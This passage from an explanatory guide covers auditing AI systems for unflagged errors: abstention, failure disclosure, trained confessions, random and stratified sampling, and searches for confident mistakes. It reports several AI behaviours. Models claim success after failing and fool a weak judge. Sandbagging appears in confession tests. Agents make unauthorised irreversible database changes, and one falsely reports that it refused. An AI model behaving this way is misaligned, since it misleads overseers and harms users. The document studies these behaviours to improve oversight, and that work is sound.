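Training helped only partly. Moon trained OLMo 3 on examples at two thresholds. At t = 0.75, the trained model answered only 1% of the questions, but adding the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to more than 93%. An audit of abstention therefore applies only to the prompts it used, and a small change to a product's instructions could invalidate its result.

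Larger models may do better. Moon reports that four leading models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold t rose. But at t = 0.75 and 0.9, all four still scored below a system that never answers, so they were answering too many questions they were likely to get wrong.

### Abstention as a way to deny service

The company that runs a system can also abuse abstention. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. Because rejecting them openly could attract a regulator's attention, the lender labels them "uncertain" and sends them through a slow review with burdensome requirements until they give up.

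The researchers show that a lender could train a model to do this. Training proceeds as usual for most applicants, but for the targeted group it pushes the model towards nearly equal probabilities for every outcome, with a small extra amount on the right one. With two outcomes and an extra 10%, the right outcome gets 55% and the wrong one 45%. The model still makes the right prediction, so an accuracy audit finds nothing wrong, but its confidence is low enough to trigger an abstention.

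An auditor can detect artificial doubt about a targeted group because it makes the model underconfident about that group. If the model reports 55% confidence but is right 90% of the time, the gap is evidence of this. To find the gap, the auditor needs reference answers for people in that group, and an average over all applicants could hide it. The gap does not prove bad intent, since models can be badly calibrated by accident. A difference in abstention rates between groups is even weaker evidence, because a model may have good reason to be less certain about some groups.

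A dishonest lender could also send the auditor false confidence scores. Rabanser and colleagues prevent this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The lender proves that its model produced the scores on the auditor's data, while keeping the model secret. The auditor still has to check calibration, because a model with artificial doubt built in would also pass this proof.

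### How admissions of failure vary between training runs

Instead of abstaining, a system can attempt a task and then say that it failed. This failure disclosure helps auditors, but it can change a lot when a developer retrains the model. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) studies a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. A program can check every solution, so there is no doubt about which attempts failed.

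The researchers started with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had already learned to report its failures. They then trained it by reinforcement learning that rewarded successful attempts but not admissions of failure. They repeated this training 20 times with different random choices. The share of puzzles solved stayed between 0.340 and 0.490, but the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 0.257 to 0.903.

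Suppose an audit tests the model that admits failure most often and the one that admits it least often, and each fails on 600 of 1,000 puzzles. Their accuracy would be identical, but the first would leave about 58 failures unacknowledged and the second about 446. Some models also claimed success outright, in 9% to 28% of their failures depending on the run.

Ten of the 20 trained models admitted failure more often than the original model did, although the average rate fell from 0.677 to 0.628. Training therefore did not steadily reduce these admissions, and the reward left their frequency undetermined. Feng and colleagues found the same with the harmless phrase "Thanks for the question". Its frequency ranged from 0 to 0.90 across runs when training gave no rule for its use, but nearly every run followed the rule perfectly when a marker in the prompt determined whether to use it.

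Very small differences changed the outcome. One experiment varied only how the computer divided each batch of work, which affects the rounding of numbers but not the mathematics of the training. Disclosure ranged from 0.186 to 0.848 across six such settings.

In another experiment, the researchers saved the full state of a training run at its halfway point and continued it ten times, changing only the random choices in the model's later attempts. The ten models admitted between 11.2% and 88.0% of their failures. This was the widest spread in eight such tests. The typical spread was much smaller (a median standard deviation of 10 percentage points) but still large enough to matter.

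#### A penalty that narrows the spread

Feng and colleagues then added a penalty for drifting from the model's original behaviour on failed attempts. Across 20 runs, the standard deviation of disclosure fell from 0.189 to 0.089. The penalty also slowed the model's progress at solving puzzles, which explains part of the improvement. The standard deviation was still 36% lower than in unpenalised models with the same average solve rate.

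In the small model, the penalty made disclosure more consistent but hardly changed its average rate. In a model with 7 billion parameters, it made disclosure both more consistent and more common, and outright false claims of success fell from 27% to 14% of failures. That model also solved slightly more puzzles with the penalty than without it.

These are narrow tasks, and smaller tests with Gemma and Phi models showed no comparable spread. But a developer cannot know in advance which kind of model it has. An auditor who has measured how often one version admits failure should measure it again after retraining, even if accuracy has not changed.

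### Trained confessions

Developers can also reward admissions directly. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and mentions any doubts. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the main answer, so the model is not penalized for admitting that it cheated.

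In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, it said it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI reports that, on average across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and did not confess in 4.4% of responses. OpenAI defines this false-negative rate as a share of all responses, including those with nothing to confess, so the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher. It would be 8.8% if the model had broken its instructions in half of all responses, and 22% if it had done so in a fifth of them. An auditor needs the share of violations that went unconfessed to calculate how many failures the confessions reveal.

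OpenAI tested whether a model would also learn to deceive the judge of its confessions. A weak judge graded both the model's main answers and its confessions. The model learned to fool the judge in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all its violations. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, suggest that honesty is easier. Solving a hard programming task may be nearly impossible, but a model that has cheated on it can easily show how, and a judge can easily check a specific admission.

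Barak and colleagues also compared the model before and after a newer version of the training. Training made the model more likely to say clearly that it had broken an instruction when it had misbehaved, and made little difference when it had not. The results varied between tests and seemed to get worse on sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. Most of the apparent misses there were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it did so to avoid a score that would have prevented its release.

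### Errors the model has not recognised

Confessions work least well on errors the model has not recognised, which are the ones that matter most for this kind of audit. According to OpenAI, almost all the missed violations happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. Barak and colleagues also found that confessions fail more often when the model is confused than when it misbehaves intentionally. A model rewarded for honesty learns to report what it has recognised, so an honest report can still be wrong.

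Asking a model to report on its work can expose an error it missed the first time, if the request makes it check that work. A model that has to assess each instruction separately may recount the words in a sentence and find 14 instead of 12. Feng and colleagues saw something similar in a task with grids. When they added examples of checking to the training, the model began to test its own answers and report failures, which it had rarely done before.

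A model that does not report an error may still have recognised it. Feng and colleagues could not determine from the outputs whether this had happened. In the number puzzles, inserting the paragraph break that usually came before a report made admissions more frequent. Adding a message that the previous attempt was wrong did not make reporting more consistent. A missing admission is therefore poor evidence that the model believed its answer. Whether the model's internal activity contains a trace of the error is a separate question.

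Barak and colleagues warn that a model might answer honestly about every topic listed for its confession and still leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about. The model's written reasoning isn't limited to those topics, so it may reveal the problem.

No form of self-report helps find an error when the model has nothing to check its answer against. If asked to confess, the museum's system could honestly report that it had read the handwriting, considered the paper and given a date in the requested format, but it would report the same thing whether the letter dated from 1843 or 1853.

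## Checking a random sample of unflagged cases

A historian with access to postal registers could catch wrong dates that the museum's system cannot flag, but having a historian check every letter would cost too much. The museum can send the historian a random sample instead. A wrong date with 97% confidence is then as likely to reach the historian as a right one. A random audit can find silent errors because it selects cases without using the system's signals and compares them with reference answers from outside the system's record.

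*PaperAnchor* (2026) describes a random audit that also measured how well other checks work. AI agents had added or changed 1,192 numbers in 40 drafts. The researchers drew 300 of these at random before looking up any automated checker's verdict, and two AI models audited each one from the raw data. The models agreed that 13 were wrong and disagreed about another 9, so roughly 4% to 7% were wrong. A person then recalculated 122 of the numbers and also found 13 errors. A program that recomputes numbers had caught 11 of those 13, but an AI audit agent had caught only 2, so the other 11 were missing from the agent's list of problems.

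The reviewer should not know which cases the system flagged, because knowing could influence the verdict. In an earlier audit for the same project, AI auditors could read the writing agents' recipes for calculating the numbers. In a second audit of the contested cases, auditors without the recipes disagreed with 17 of the 40 errors the first audit had reported.

### What 600 random checks reveal

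In the worked example, reviewing the flags left the number of errors among the 9,000 unflagged answers completely open. Suppose the auditor now picks 600 of those answers at random and compares each with a reference answer. Since 300 of the 9,000 are wrong, the sample should contain about 20 errors. The auditor doesn't know about the 300, but sees an error rate of 20 ÷ 600, or 3.3%, and can calculate a range around it. A common approximation is

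p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the error rate in the sample and n is the number of checks. Ranges calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of samples. Here the range is 1.9% to 4.8%, or roughly 170 to 430 errors. (An exact calculation gives about 180 to 460.)

| | After reviewing the flags | After 600 random checks as well |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the unflagged answers | 0 to 9,000 | 170 to 430 |
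| Overall error rate | 5% to 95% | 6.7% to 9.3% |
| Error recall | 5.3% to 100% | 54% to 75% |
| Residual risk | 0% to 100% | 1.9% to 4.8% |

The sample does not prove that the true number of errors lies in this range. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) points out that the checked answers alone do not determine the unchecked ones. Finding 20 errors in 600 answers is logically compatible with any total from 20 to 8,420, but random selection makes most of those totals extremely unlikely. If half of the unflagged answers were wrong, a random sample of 600 would almost never contain only 20 errors. This argument does not hold if the auditor chose the 600 by hand.

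Precision depends mainly on the number of checks. The same 600 checks would give nearly the same range of percentages for nine million answers, and halving that range takes about four times as many checks.

Random checks are an inefficient way to find individual errors. Reviewing 600 flagged answers would turn up about 300 errors, compared with the 20 found in the random audit, and about 280 silent errors remain after that audit. The company can use the audit to estimate how large the problem is and decide whether to pay for a wider search.

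### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers face the same problem when they search for evidence. Each side in a lawsuit may have to hand over its relevant documents, and software often selects the likely ones from a collection too large to read. Nobody reads the documents the software discards, so mistakes among them stay hidden. Cormack and Grossman, in *Engineering Quality and Reliability in Technology-Assisted Review*, cite a 1985 study in which teams of lawyers and paralegals believed their keyword searches had found 75% of the relevant documents when they had found 20%.

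In an elusion test, lawyers read a random sample of the documents that a search discarded to estimate how many relevant ones it missed. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, published by ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, gives an example in which lawyers sample 383 of 100,000 discarded documents and find 5 relevant ones. They can then estimate with 95% confidence that between 0.4% and 3% of the discarded documents are relevant, so the search missed 400 to 3,000.

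Whether that is a good result depends on how many relevant documents the search found. Recall, here the share of relevant documents found, differs greatly between two searches with the same test result:

| Relevant documents found | Relevant documents missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 400 to 3,000 | 91% to 99% |
| 4,000 | 400 to 3,000 | 57% to 91% |

Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, give the extreme case of a search that finds nothing in a collection where 1% of the documents are relevant. Only 1% of the discarded documents are relevant, which looks excellent, but recall is zero. Similarly, a residual risk of 1% may mean that an AI system flags nearly all of its errors, or that it makes few errors and flags none of them.

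Lawyers can calculate the sample size from the recall they need. To show at least 75% recall with 4,000 documents found, they must show that the search missed no more than 1,333, or 1.33% of the 100,000. ACEDS calculates that a sample of 1,078 with at most 7 relevant documents would be enough.

#### Why the discarded documents are not enough

People also make mistakes with the documents they do read. If a reviewer marks a relevant document as irrelevant, a sample of the unread documents can't reveal the mistake. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* illustrates this with a collection of five million documents:

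| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked as relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Reviewers marked as irrelevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Discarded unread | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

A lawyer who samples only the unread documents assumes that the reviewers were always right, and so estimates recall at 250,000 ÷ 330,000, or 76%. With all three samples, recall is 225,000 ÷ 605,000, or 37%.

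The article also quotes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave. A sample of the documents that the software had discarded contained nothing relevant, so the software reported 100% recall. An expert then reviewed a random sample of the whole collection without knowing how the earlier process had treated each document, and measured 64%. The reviewers had lost the rest. Courts in lawsuits over Uber and insulin prices have rejected plans to sample only the discarded documents. (The article's author has advised the plaintiffs' lawyers in both cases.)

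An audit of an AI system should therefore also sample the flagged answers that reviewers approved. The reviewer in the worked example makes no mistakes. If the reviewer had instead approved 100 of the 500 flagged wrong answers, an auditor who sampled only the unflagged answers would estimate that the process caught 400 of 700 errors, or 57%. The true figure would be 400 of 800, or 50%.

### When the sample contains no errors

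A sample without errors does not show that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that n random checks all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing such a sample satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is approximately p = 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n checks without an error, the auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3 ÷ n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the rule to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

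If the auditor in the worked example had found no errors in 600 checks, the limit would be 0.5%, which still allows up to 45 errors among the 9,000 answers. For 1,600 clean checks, Grossman and Cormack give a limit of 0.23% instead of the rule's 0.19%, because they calculate a two-sided range, whose upper end is about 3.7 ÷ n.

The rule also shows why random audits are expensive when errors are rare. An auditor needs about 3,000 checks without an error to bound the error rate at 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 to bound it at 1 in 10,000. At $4 a check, as in the earlier invoice example, 30,000 checks would cost $120,000. A single error among them would raise the limit to about 1.6 in 10,000, and the auditor would have to check more cases.

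A sample chosen to give a fixed margin of error can be too small to measure rare errors. Grossman and Cormack criticise routinely reviewing about 2,400 documents because a calculator gives a margin of ±2 percentage points for that sample size. That margin is precise enough for a rate near 50%, but nearly useless for deciding whether a rate is 0.1% or 1%.

Even a few errors found at random can help test another method of finding errors. Cormack and Grossman propose such a test for document searches. Reviewers first draw documents at random until they have ten relevant ones, which are kept hidden from the search. The search then continues until it has found all ten. If it had found less than 70% of the relevant documents, the chance that it had found all ten would be below 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. An auditor could test a method of searching for silent errors in the same way. Collecting ten errors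 takes about 1,000 random checks when 1% of cases contain one, but about 100,000 when 0.01% do.

### Sampling some groups more heavily

An auditor can often get a more precise estimate from the same number of checks by dividing the cases into groups, or strata, and sampling at random within each. The groups may differ in confidence, subject or source. To estimate the overall error rate, the auditor multiplies each group's error rate by its share of all cases and adds up the results.

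Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 6,000 of the unflagged answers have 95% confidence and include 120 errors, while 3,000 have 99% confidence and include 180. An auditor who checks 300 from each group should find 6 errors in the larger group and 18 in the smaller. The raw rate is 24 ÷ 600, or 4%, which is too high because the smaller group supplied half of the sample. Weighting corrects this:

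(2/3 × 2%) + (1/3 × 6%) = 3.3%

The estimate is still right here, even though the answers with higher confidence were wrong more often. Choi and colleagues prove that, in general, the confidence scores do not need to be calibrated, because they only sort the answers into groups, and the random checks measure the accuracy of each group.

*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) shows how much weighting can change an estimated error rate. The researchers rechecked 90 of 1,400 labels that language models had assigned to tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark, sampling more from the categories that indicated a problem. Two labels were wrong, a raw rate of 2.2%. Both were among the 25 checked in a category of 149 tasks, so the weighted estimate is 149 × 2 ÷ 25, or about 12 wrong labels, which is 0.85% of the 1,400. The researchers warn that categories without an observed error may still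 contain some, so 0.85% is not an upper limit.

A stratified sample can be less accurate than a simple random sample if the checks are divided badly. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5 on 8,000 exam questions, of which it had answered 80.54% correctly. When they split 200 checks equally among the confidence groups, the estimate's typical error was 4.56 percentage points, because too many checks went to small groups. When they split the checks in proportion to group size, it was 2.46 points. A simple random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points.

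The most precise estimate comes from sampling each group in proportion to its size multiplied by √(p × (1 − p)), where p is its error rate. If two groups are the same size and have error rates of 1% and 10%, the second should get about three times as many checks. The auditor doesn't know these rates in advance, but can estimate them from a first sample.

*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) uses a first sample to decide where to check next in an audit of job postings that the AI model Qwen had labelled as remote or not. Among the first 350 postings, the auditors found 62 remote jobs that the model had missed and 8 that it had wrongly labelled remote. Checking only the postings labelled remote would have found none of the misses. Misses accounted for an estimated 91% of the bias, so under the paper's rule for dividing further checks, the second round should go to postings that the model had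 not labelled remote.

#### Adjusting the sample after every check

In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) predict each group's error rate from the results so far and update the predictions after every check to decide where to sample next. They reserve 30% of the sampling probability for ordinary random selection, so every record keeps some chance of being picked next. To correct for the uneven sampling, a record from a group sampled at three times the normal rate counts one third as much. Bad predictions make the audit slower but do not bias the estimate.

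An auditor who recalculates an ordinary 95% range after every check, and stops when the range looks good, will be wrong more than 5% of the time. Lin and colleagues therefore use a confidence sequence, a series of ranges wide enough to keep their 95% coverage whenever the auditor stops.

They tested the method on labels in existing datasets, where they already had corrected labels to serve as reference answers. The audit stopped when it had estimated the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points at 95.5% confidence. These are the median numbers of checks over 100 simulated audits:

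| Dataset | Records | Simple random sampling | Adaptive sampling | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReImageNet (photographs) | 30,908 | 1,539 | 1,394 | 9% |
| Wildlife records from Kenya | 33,403 | 814 | 603 | 26% |
| CIFAR-10N (small images) | 50,000 | 980 | 790 | 19% |
| CleanCoNLL (words in news text) | 301,353 | 293 | 281 | 4% |

In ReImageNet, 8.09% of the original labels were wrong. Adaptive sampling reduced the number of checks needed only modestly, perhaps because about 1,400 checks gave little information about each of the 964 groups. Adaptive sampling helps most when groups differ a lot and the auditor can quickly find out how they differ.

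Being able to stop at any time also requires more checks. A conventional calculation for ReImageNet, with the sample size fixed in advance, needs only 748, but it relies on an approximation and assumes the auditor already knows how much the labels vary.

An error rate also counts every mistake equally. In Kenya, the wildlife records help determine conservation payments to landowners. The original labels gave a diversity score of 8.16, but the experts' corrections reduced it to 4.94. Labelling a cow as a lion affects this score far more than confusing two common species, so Lin and colleagues can also prioritise checking the labels whose correction would change the score most.

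### Errors that leave no trace in the file

The United States already uses random audits to measure errors in food assistance. Every month, states draw a random sample of households that receive benefits from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). Auditors re-examine the files, interview the participants again and collect new information, so they can discover a job that an applicant never mentioned even when nothing in the original file suggests it.

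*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) uses the results of these audits to simulate ways of preventing errors before payment. From October 2027, states must pay part of the benefits if their payment errors reach 6% of the total. In the simulation, an AI system reads each file and flags contradictions, such as a wage that differs from the pay stub. It cannot flag income the applicant did not report. In an ordinary review, a staff member checks whole parts of a case, such as earned income, without a flag to point to the problem.

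In the simulation, 27 jurisdictions started at or above 6%. Checking only the AI's flags brought 19 of them below that threshold. Ordinary reviews, starting with the cases a statistical model rated riskiest, brought 25 below it. Checking all the flags and then reviewing the riskiest unflagged cases brought 26 below it. In jurisdictions where both ordinary reviews and the combined method succeeded, ordinary reviews typically cost about seven times as much. The simulation selected cases for review by risk rather than at random, but the model that ranked them was trained on earlier years' random audits.

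Chohlas-Wood assumed, without measuring, that the AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and that an ordinary check has a 50% chance of correcting all the errors in its part of the case, including undisclosed income. The 50% figure is optimistic if the reviewer only rereads the file, because the reviewer would then have no more information about a hidden job than the AI. It is more plausible if the reviewer can contact the applicant or an employer. The results for AI alone also depend on what information the AI has. It brought only 14 of the 27 jurisdictions below the threshold when it could detect a narrower range of errors, but all 27 when Chohlas-Wood assumed that it could also detect unreported information.

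### When the reference answers are wrong

The accuracy of a random audit depends on the accuracy of its reference answers. Suppose the reviewer in the worked example rejects 1% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones. After checking all 9,000 unflagged answers, the reviewer would report 357 errors (87 false alarms and 270 real errors) instead of the true 300. If the system had made no errors, the reviewer would still report 90. Reviewer mistakes therefore matter most when the system is very accurate.

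An auditor who knows how often the reviewer makes each kind of mistake can correct for them. Choi and colleagues give the formula

accuracy = (q − a) ÷ (s − a)

where q is the share of all answers that the reviewer accepts, s is the share of right answers accepted and a is the share of wrong answers accepted. In the example, (0.9603 − 0.10) ÷ (0.99 − 0.10) = 0.967, which gives the correct 300 errors. But measuring s and a requires a set of more reliable reference answers. Choi and colleagues considered using a language model as the reviewer and found that this would rarely save human effort. On the exam questions, only 6 of 56 pairings of models would need fewer human judgements than checking the answers directly, even under idealised assumptions.

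Published answer keys can contain many errors. *SALUS* (2026) reports a manual review of 200 randomly chosen tasks from BIRD, a benchmark in which a system turns questions into database queries. The reviewers found errors in 68 tasks (34%). BIRD's team later updated 21 of those 68 tasks and left the other 47 unchanged.

Mistakes in judging correctness can undermine a formal guarantee. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, studied database systems that abstain when unsure, using a threshold meant to keep the risk of returning a wrong answer at or below 10%. The usual test of correctness runs the system's query and a reference query on one database and compares the results. But two queries with different meanings can return the same table by chance, and the reference query may itself be wrong. They estimate that 17.5% of the questions had a defective reference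 query. When two experts judged the answers instead, the risk was 20.0% for one model and 17.2% for another.

Deciding what counts as an error is sometimes difficult. *One note in three* (2026) examined notes that AI systems wrote from medical consultations. The share with a reported error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending only on how strict the review standard was. Auditors should therefore publish their standard along with the error rate.

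### Cases that the sample does not include

A random sample describes only the collection the auditor drew it from. An audit of 600 typed forms doesn't show how the system reads handwriting, and a sample of last year's questions may not represent next year's. Some cases never enter the collection. The SNAP sample described above includes only households that receive benefits, so it cannot show whether the state wrongly turned other families away.

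A representative sample can also include too few cases from a small group to reveal a problem there. If 1% of the unflagged answers concern a rare disease, a sample of 600 will contain about six of them. Even if half of those are wrong, the audit will find only about three such errors, and the auditor may not notice what they have in common. Grossman and Cormack warn that a document search can similarly have good recall and still miss a small, unusual group that matters more than all the rest. They recommend adding targeted searches for such cases.

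### Agents that fail only some of the time

An AI agent may complete a task safely on one run and cause damage on the next. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) tested nine models on 20 tasks in simulated business software, over 2,128 runs. After each run, a program compared the database with its original state and looked for irreversible changes that the agent had no authority to make. No model caused damage on every run of any task.

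A single test can easily miss a dangerous task. In the main group of models, 13 combinations of model and task caused damage at least once. On average, a single run of one of these would have caused no damage 80% of the time. In a second group with only five such combinations, the figure was 57.5%.

If an agent causes damage on a share p of its runs, the chance that k runs are all clean is (1 − p)ᵏ. Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage on 5 of 32 runs (about 16%) of a task that required approval before a change. At that rate, four runs would all be clean slightly more than half the time. An auditor would need about 18 runs to bring the chance of seeing no damage below 5%.

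By comparing databases, Khurdi also caught failures that the agent misreported. In 12 of 16 runs of the same task, Llama-3.3-70b made the forbidden change and then stated that it had refused. An auditor who read only the transcripts would have recorded 12 safe refusals. This behaviour was largely specific to that model.

The 80% does not apply to agents in general, because Khurdi designed the tasks to cause damage some of the time. An auditor who only wants an overall failure rate does not need repeated runs. One run on each of 600 randomly chosen tasks estimates that rate without bias, because occasional failures turn up in the sample as often as they do in use. But to call a single task safe, the auditor must repeat it, and by the rule of three, even 30 clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10%.

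## Searching for confident mistakes and unmentioned influences

Random checks can estimate how common silent errors are, but they find few of them. An auditor who wants to correct the errors, or learn what they have in common, has to search where they are likely to be. But like a review of flagged cases, a search gives no error rate for the cases it leaves out.

### Paying people to fool a classifier

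The first searches dealt with classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. *Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, describes a firm that scans web pages for hate speech so that advertisers can keep their ads away from it. If the classifier labels a hateful page harmless, usually nobody finds out.

Such pages are also very hard to find at random. Suppose that 0.1% of pages contain hate speech and the classifier correctly labels 95% of both hateful and harmless pages. Then 1 in 20,000 pages is a hateful page that it passes (0.001 × 0.05). A random sample of 20,000 pages would contain about one of these, along with about 1,000 harmless pages wrongly marked as hateful. Sampling only the pages that the classifier passed would avoid those false alarms, but finding one hateful page would still take about 19,000 checks.

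Reviewing the pages the classifier is least confident about finds more errors, but not the ones the classifier makes with confidence. In 2011, Attenberg and colleagues instead paid people to look for pages that would fool the classifier.

The game took several attempts to get right. At first, workers recruited online got 1 cent for every five web addresses they submitted and up to 50 cents for each page that separate, trusted judges decided the classifier had got wrong. The judges took from a few minutes to a few hours, so players could not tell how well they were doing. The next version showed players the classifier's verdict immediately. They then looked for harmless pages marked as hateful, which are easy to find and were not what the researchers wanted. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the verdict was wrong.

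The researchers then split the game in two, one for offensive pages classified as harmless and one for the reverse, so they could quickly reject submissions of the wrong kind. Finally, they paid a larger bonus the more confident the classifier was in its mistake, from the full 50 cents at 100% confidence to less at 75%.

The hate speech classifier misclassified 27% of the pages that players submitted, and a second classifier, for adult content, misclassified just over 25%. Students who inspected a random sample drawn equally from each level of confidence found errors in 9% and 16% of the pages, respectively. This comparison overstates the game's advantage, because players saw the classifier's verdict before deciding whether to submit a page, and the pages they chose not to submit did not count. The kinds of error are more informative than the rates, because a quarter of the errors that players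 found were offensive pages that the classifier had passed with 100% confidence, while most errors in the random sample were pages it had classified with low confidence.

The players' finds also had something in common. A new classifier trained on some of them did well on the rest, which would be unlikely if each were an isolated oddity. It did poorly on the errors from the random sample, so the two methods had found different kinds of mistake. The players added knowledge of what offensive pages look like, including kinds the developers may not have considered. (The paper mentions real pages that express hatred of dwarves and of data miners.)

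### Deciding where to spend expert checks

In *Beat the Machine*, people did all the searching. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) used an algorithm to choose the cases and an expert only to give the right answers. In their example, a classifier trained on photos of black dogs and of white or brown cats learns to go by colour, so it confidently labels a white dog as a cat.

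The auditor first picks a label for which mistakes are serious, such as "cat", and collects every case the model gave that label with more than 65% confidence. The algorithm sorts these cases into groups with similar features and similar confidence, and gives each group a short description. It then must choose which group the expert should check next. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who must find out which of several slot machines pays best while playing them.

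The algorithm starts with one case from each group. After that it always picks the group with the highest score, which in simplified form is

score = average reward so far + √(2 × log N ÷ n)

where N is the total number of checks and n is the number in that group. A confident error earns a reward of 1, less a charge for the expert's time. The second term favours groups that the algorithm has hardly tried.

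Suppose 4 of 10 checks in group A found errors and neither of the 2 checks in group B did. If we ignore the charge, A scores 0.40 + 0.70 = 1.10 and B scores 0 + 1.58 = 1.58, so the next check goes to B. If three more checks in B find nothing, its score drops below A's and the algorithm returns to A.

A group can also run out of errors, since the expert never checks the same case twice. The full method therefore gives old results less weight as the number of unchecked cases in a group falls. A result recorded when a group had 40 unchecked cases counts half as much once 20 remain.

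Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on photos of cats and dogs, two sets of sentences about films, and Amazon reviews, where the classifier had trained on electronics reviews and had to judge book reviews. The expert could check 20% of the confident cases. On the photos, the method scored higher than checking at random, checking the least confident cases, or searching for photos unlike the training data. It concentrated on groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs and mostly skipped the white cats, because the classifier had seen white cats in training and rarely got them wrong.

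The method assumes that confident errors cluster together and that the features available to the auditor can tell the clusters apart. If either assumption fails, the method does no better than searching blindly. In three of the four tests, the researchers created the clusters themselves by removing certain kinds of example from the training data. The tests show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not how often they hold in real systems.

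### Rewarding variety

A bandit algorithm gets the same reward for finding the tenth copy of a mistake as for finding the first example of a new one. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, saw the resulting repetition in a similar test with photos, where most of the first five errors found by the best possible bandit strategy showed tabby cats near a cage.

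They proposed a reward that depends on how much of the collection the known errors resemble:

reward = sum over all confident cases of (confidence × similarity to the nearest error found)

Similarity is 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones. Suppose the museum's system has misdated three letters with equal confidence. Letters A and B are in the same handwriting and have a similarity of 0.9, but C has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. Once the historian has found A, finding B adds only 0.1 to the total similarity, while finding C adds 0.9. The bandit's rule would give B and C the same reward.

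At each step, the algorithm multiplies each case's possible gain by the estimated chance that the case is an error, and checks the case with the highest result. It updates the estimates as the expert's answers come in.

On the same four kinds of data, this search's reward was between 24% and 46% higher than the bandit algorithm's. On average, it was 61% of what a similar search would get if it were given the locations of all the errors in advance. But Bansal and Weld defined this reward themselves, and the bandit algorithm is not designed to maximise it. The results show that the new search finds more varied errors. Whether variety is worth more than quantity depends on what the auditor wants. A developer who needs to know what kinds of mistake a system makes will probably prefer variety.

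### Errors that the confidence scores already predict

In *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, Maurer and Bennette (2018) reran the coverage search on 1,000 random samples from each of the four datasets, with 100 checks per sample. Checking the least confident cases first earned a higher coverage reward on all four, the opposite of what Bansal and Weld had found. Their explanation is that the reward depends on the confidence of the cases near an error, not of the error itself. A search can therefore score well by collecting many errors with fairly low confidence, which are easier to find.

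Their main objection is to the goal of these searches. A well-calibrated classifier should be wrong about 35% of the time when its confidence is 65%. A search that finds those errors has only confirmed that the scores are accurate. Maurer and Bennette therefore look for places where a classifier is wrong more often than its confidence implies, and they measure success with a ratio adapted from medical statistics:

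standardised discovery ratio = errors found ÷ sum of (1 − confidence) over the cases checked

The denominator is the number of errors the scores predict. If they predict 10, finding 10 gives a ratio of 1, and finding 30 gives a ratio of 3.

Their own search gives each error a reward of log(1 ÷ (1 − confidence)), which is about 1.0 at 65% confidence and 4.6 at 99%. To spread out the errors it finds, it subtracts the average distance from each case to the nearest known error. On two of the datasets, the classifiers were most overconfident near the 65% threshold, and all the methods had similar ratios. On the other two, where the overconfidence was at higher confidence scores, the new search usually did best. On the photos, its median ratio was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of the bandit algorithm.

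The ratio can reveal problems that don't show up in an average. In the earlier example, a system confuses minutes with hours. If a search concentrated on its time conversions, every answer checked would be wrong despite the system's 80% confidence, and the ratio would be 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5.

Still, an error that the scores predict does as much harm as any other. In the worked example, if the 9,000 unflagged answers all have 97% confidence, the scores predict 270 errors and there are 300. The ratio is only 1.1, yet 300 people have received a wrong answer without a warning. The ratio is useful for finding where the confidence scores mislead, but an auditor who wants to correct individual mistakes should count every error.

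### Changing one detail of the input

All of these searches require someone who can determine the right answer. An auditor can find some faults without knowing the right answer, by changing a detail that should not matter and asking again. If a system approves one loan application and rejects another that differs only in the applicant's religion, at least one of the decisions is wrong. As with the three birthdays earlier, the comparison does not show which. The auditor needs no outside information except the judgement that religion should not affect the decision.

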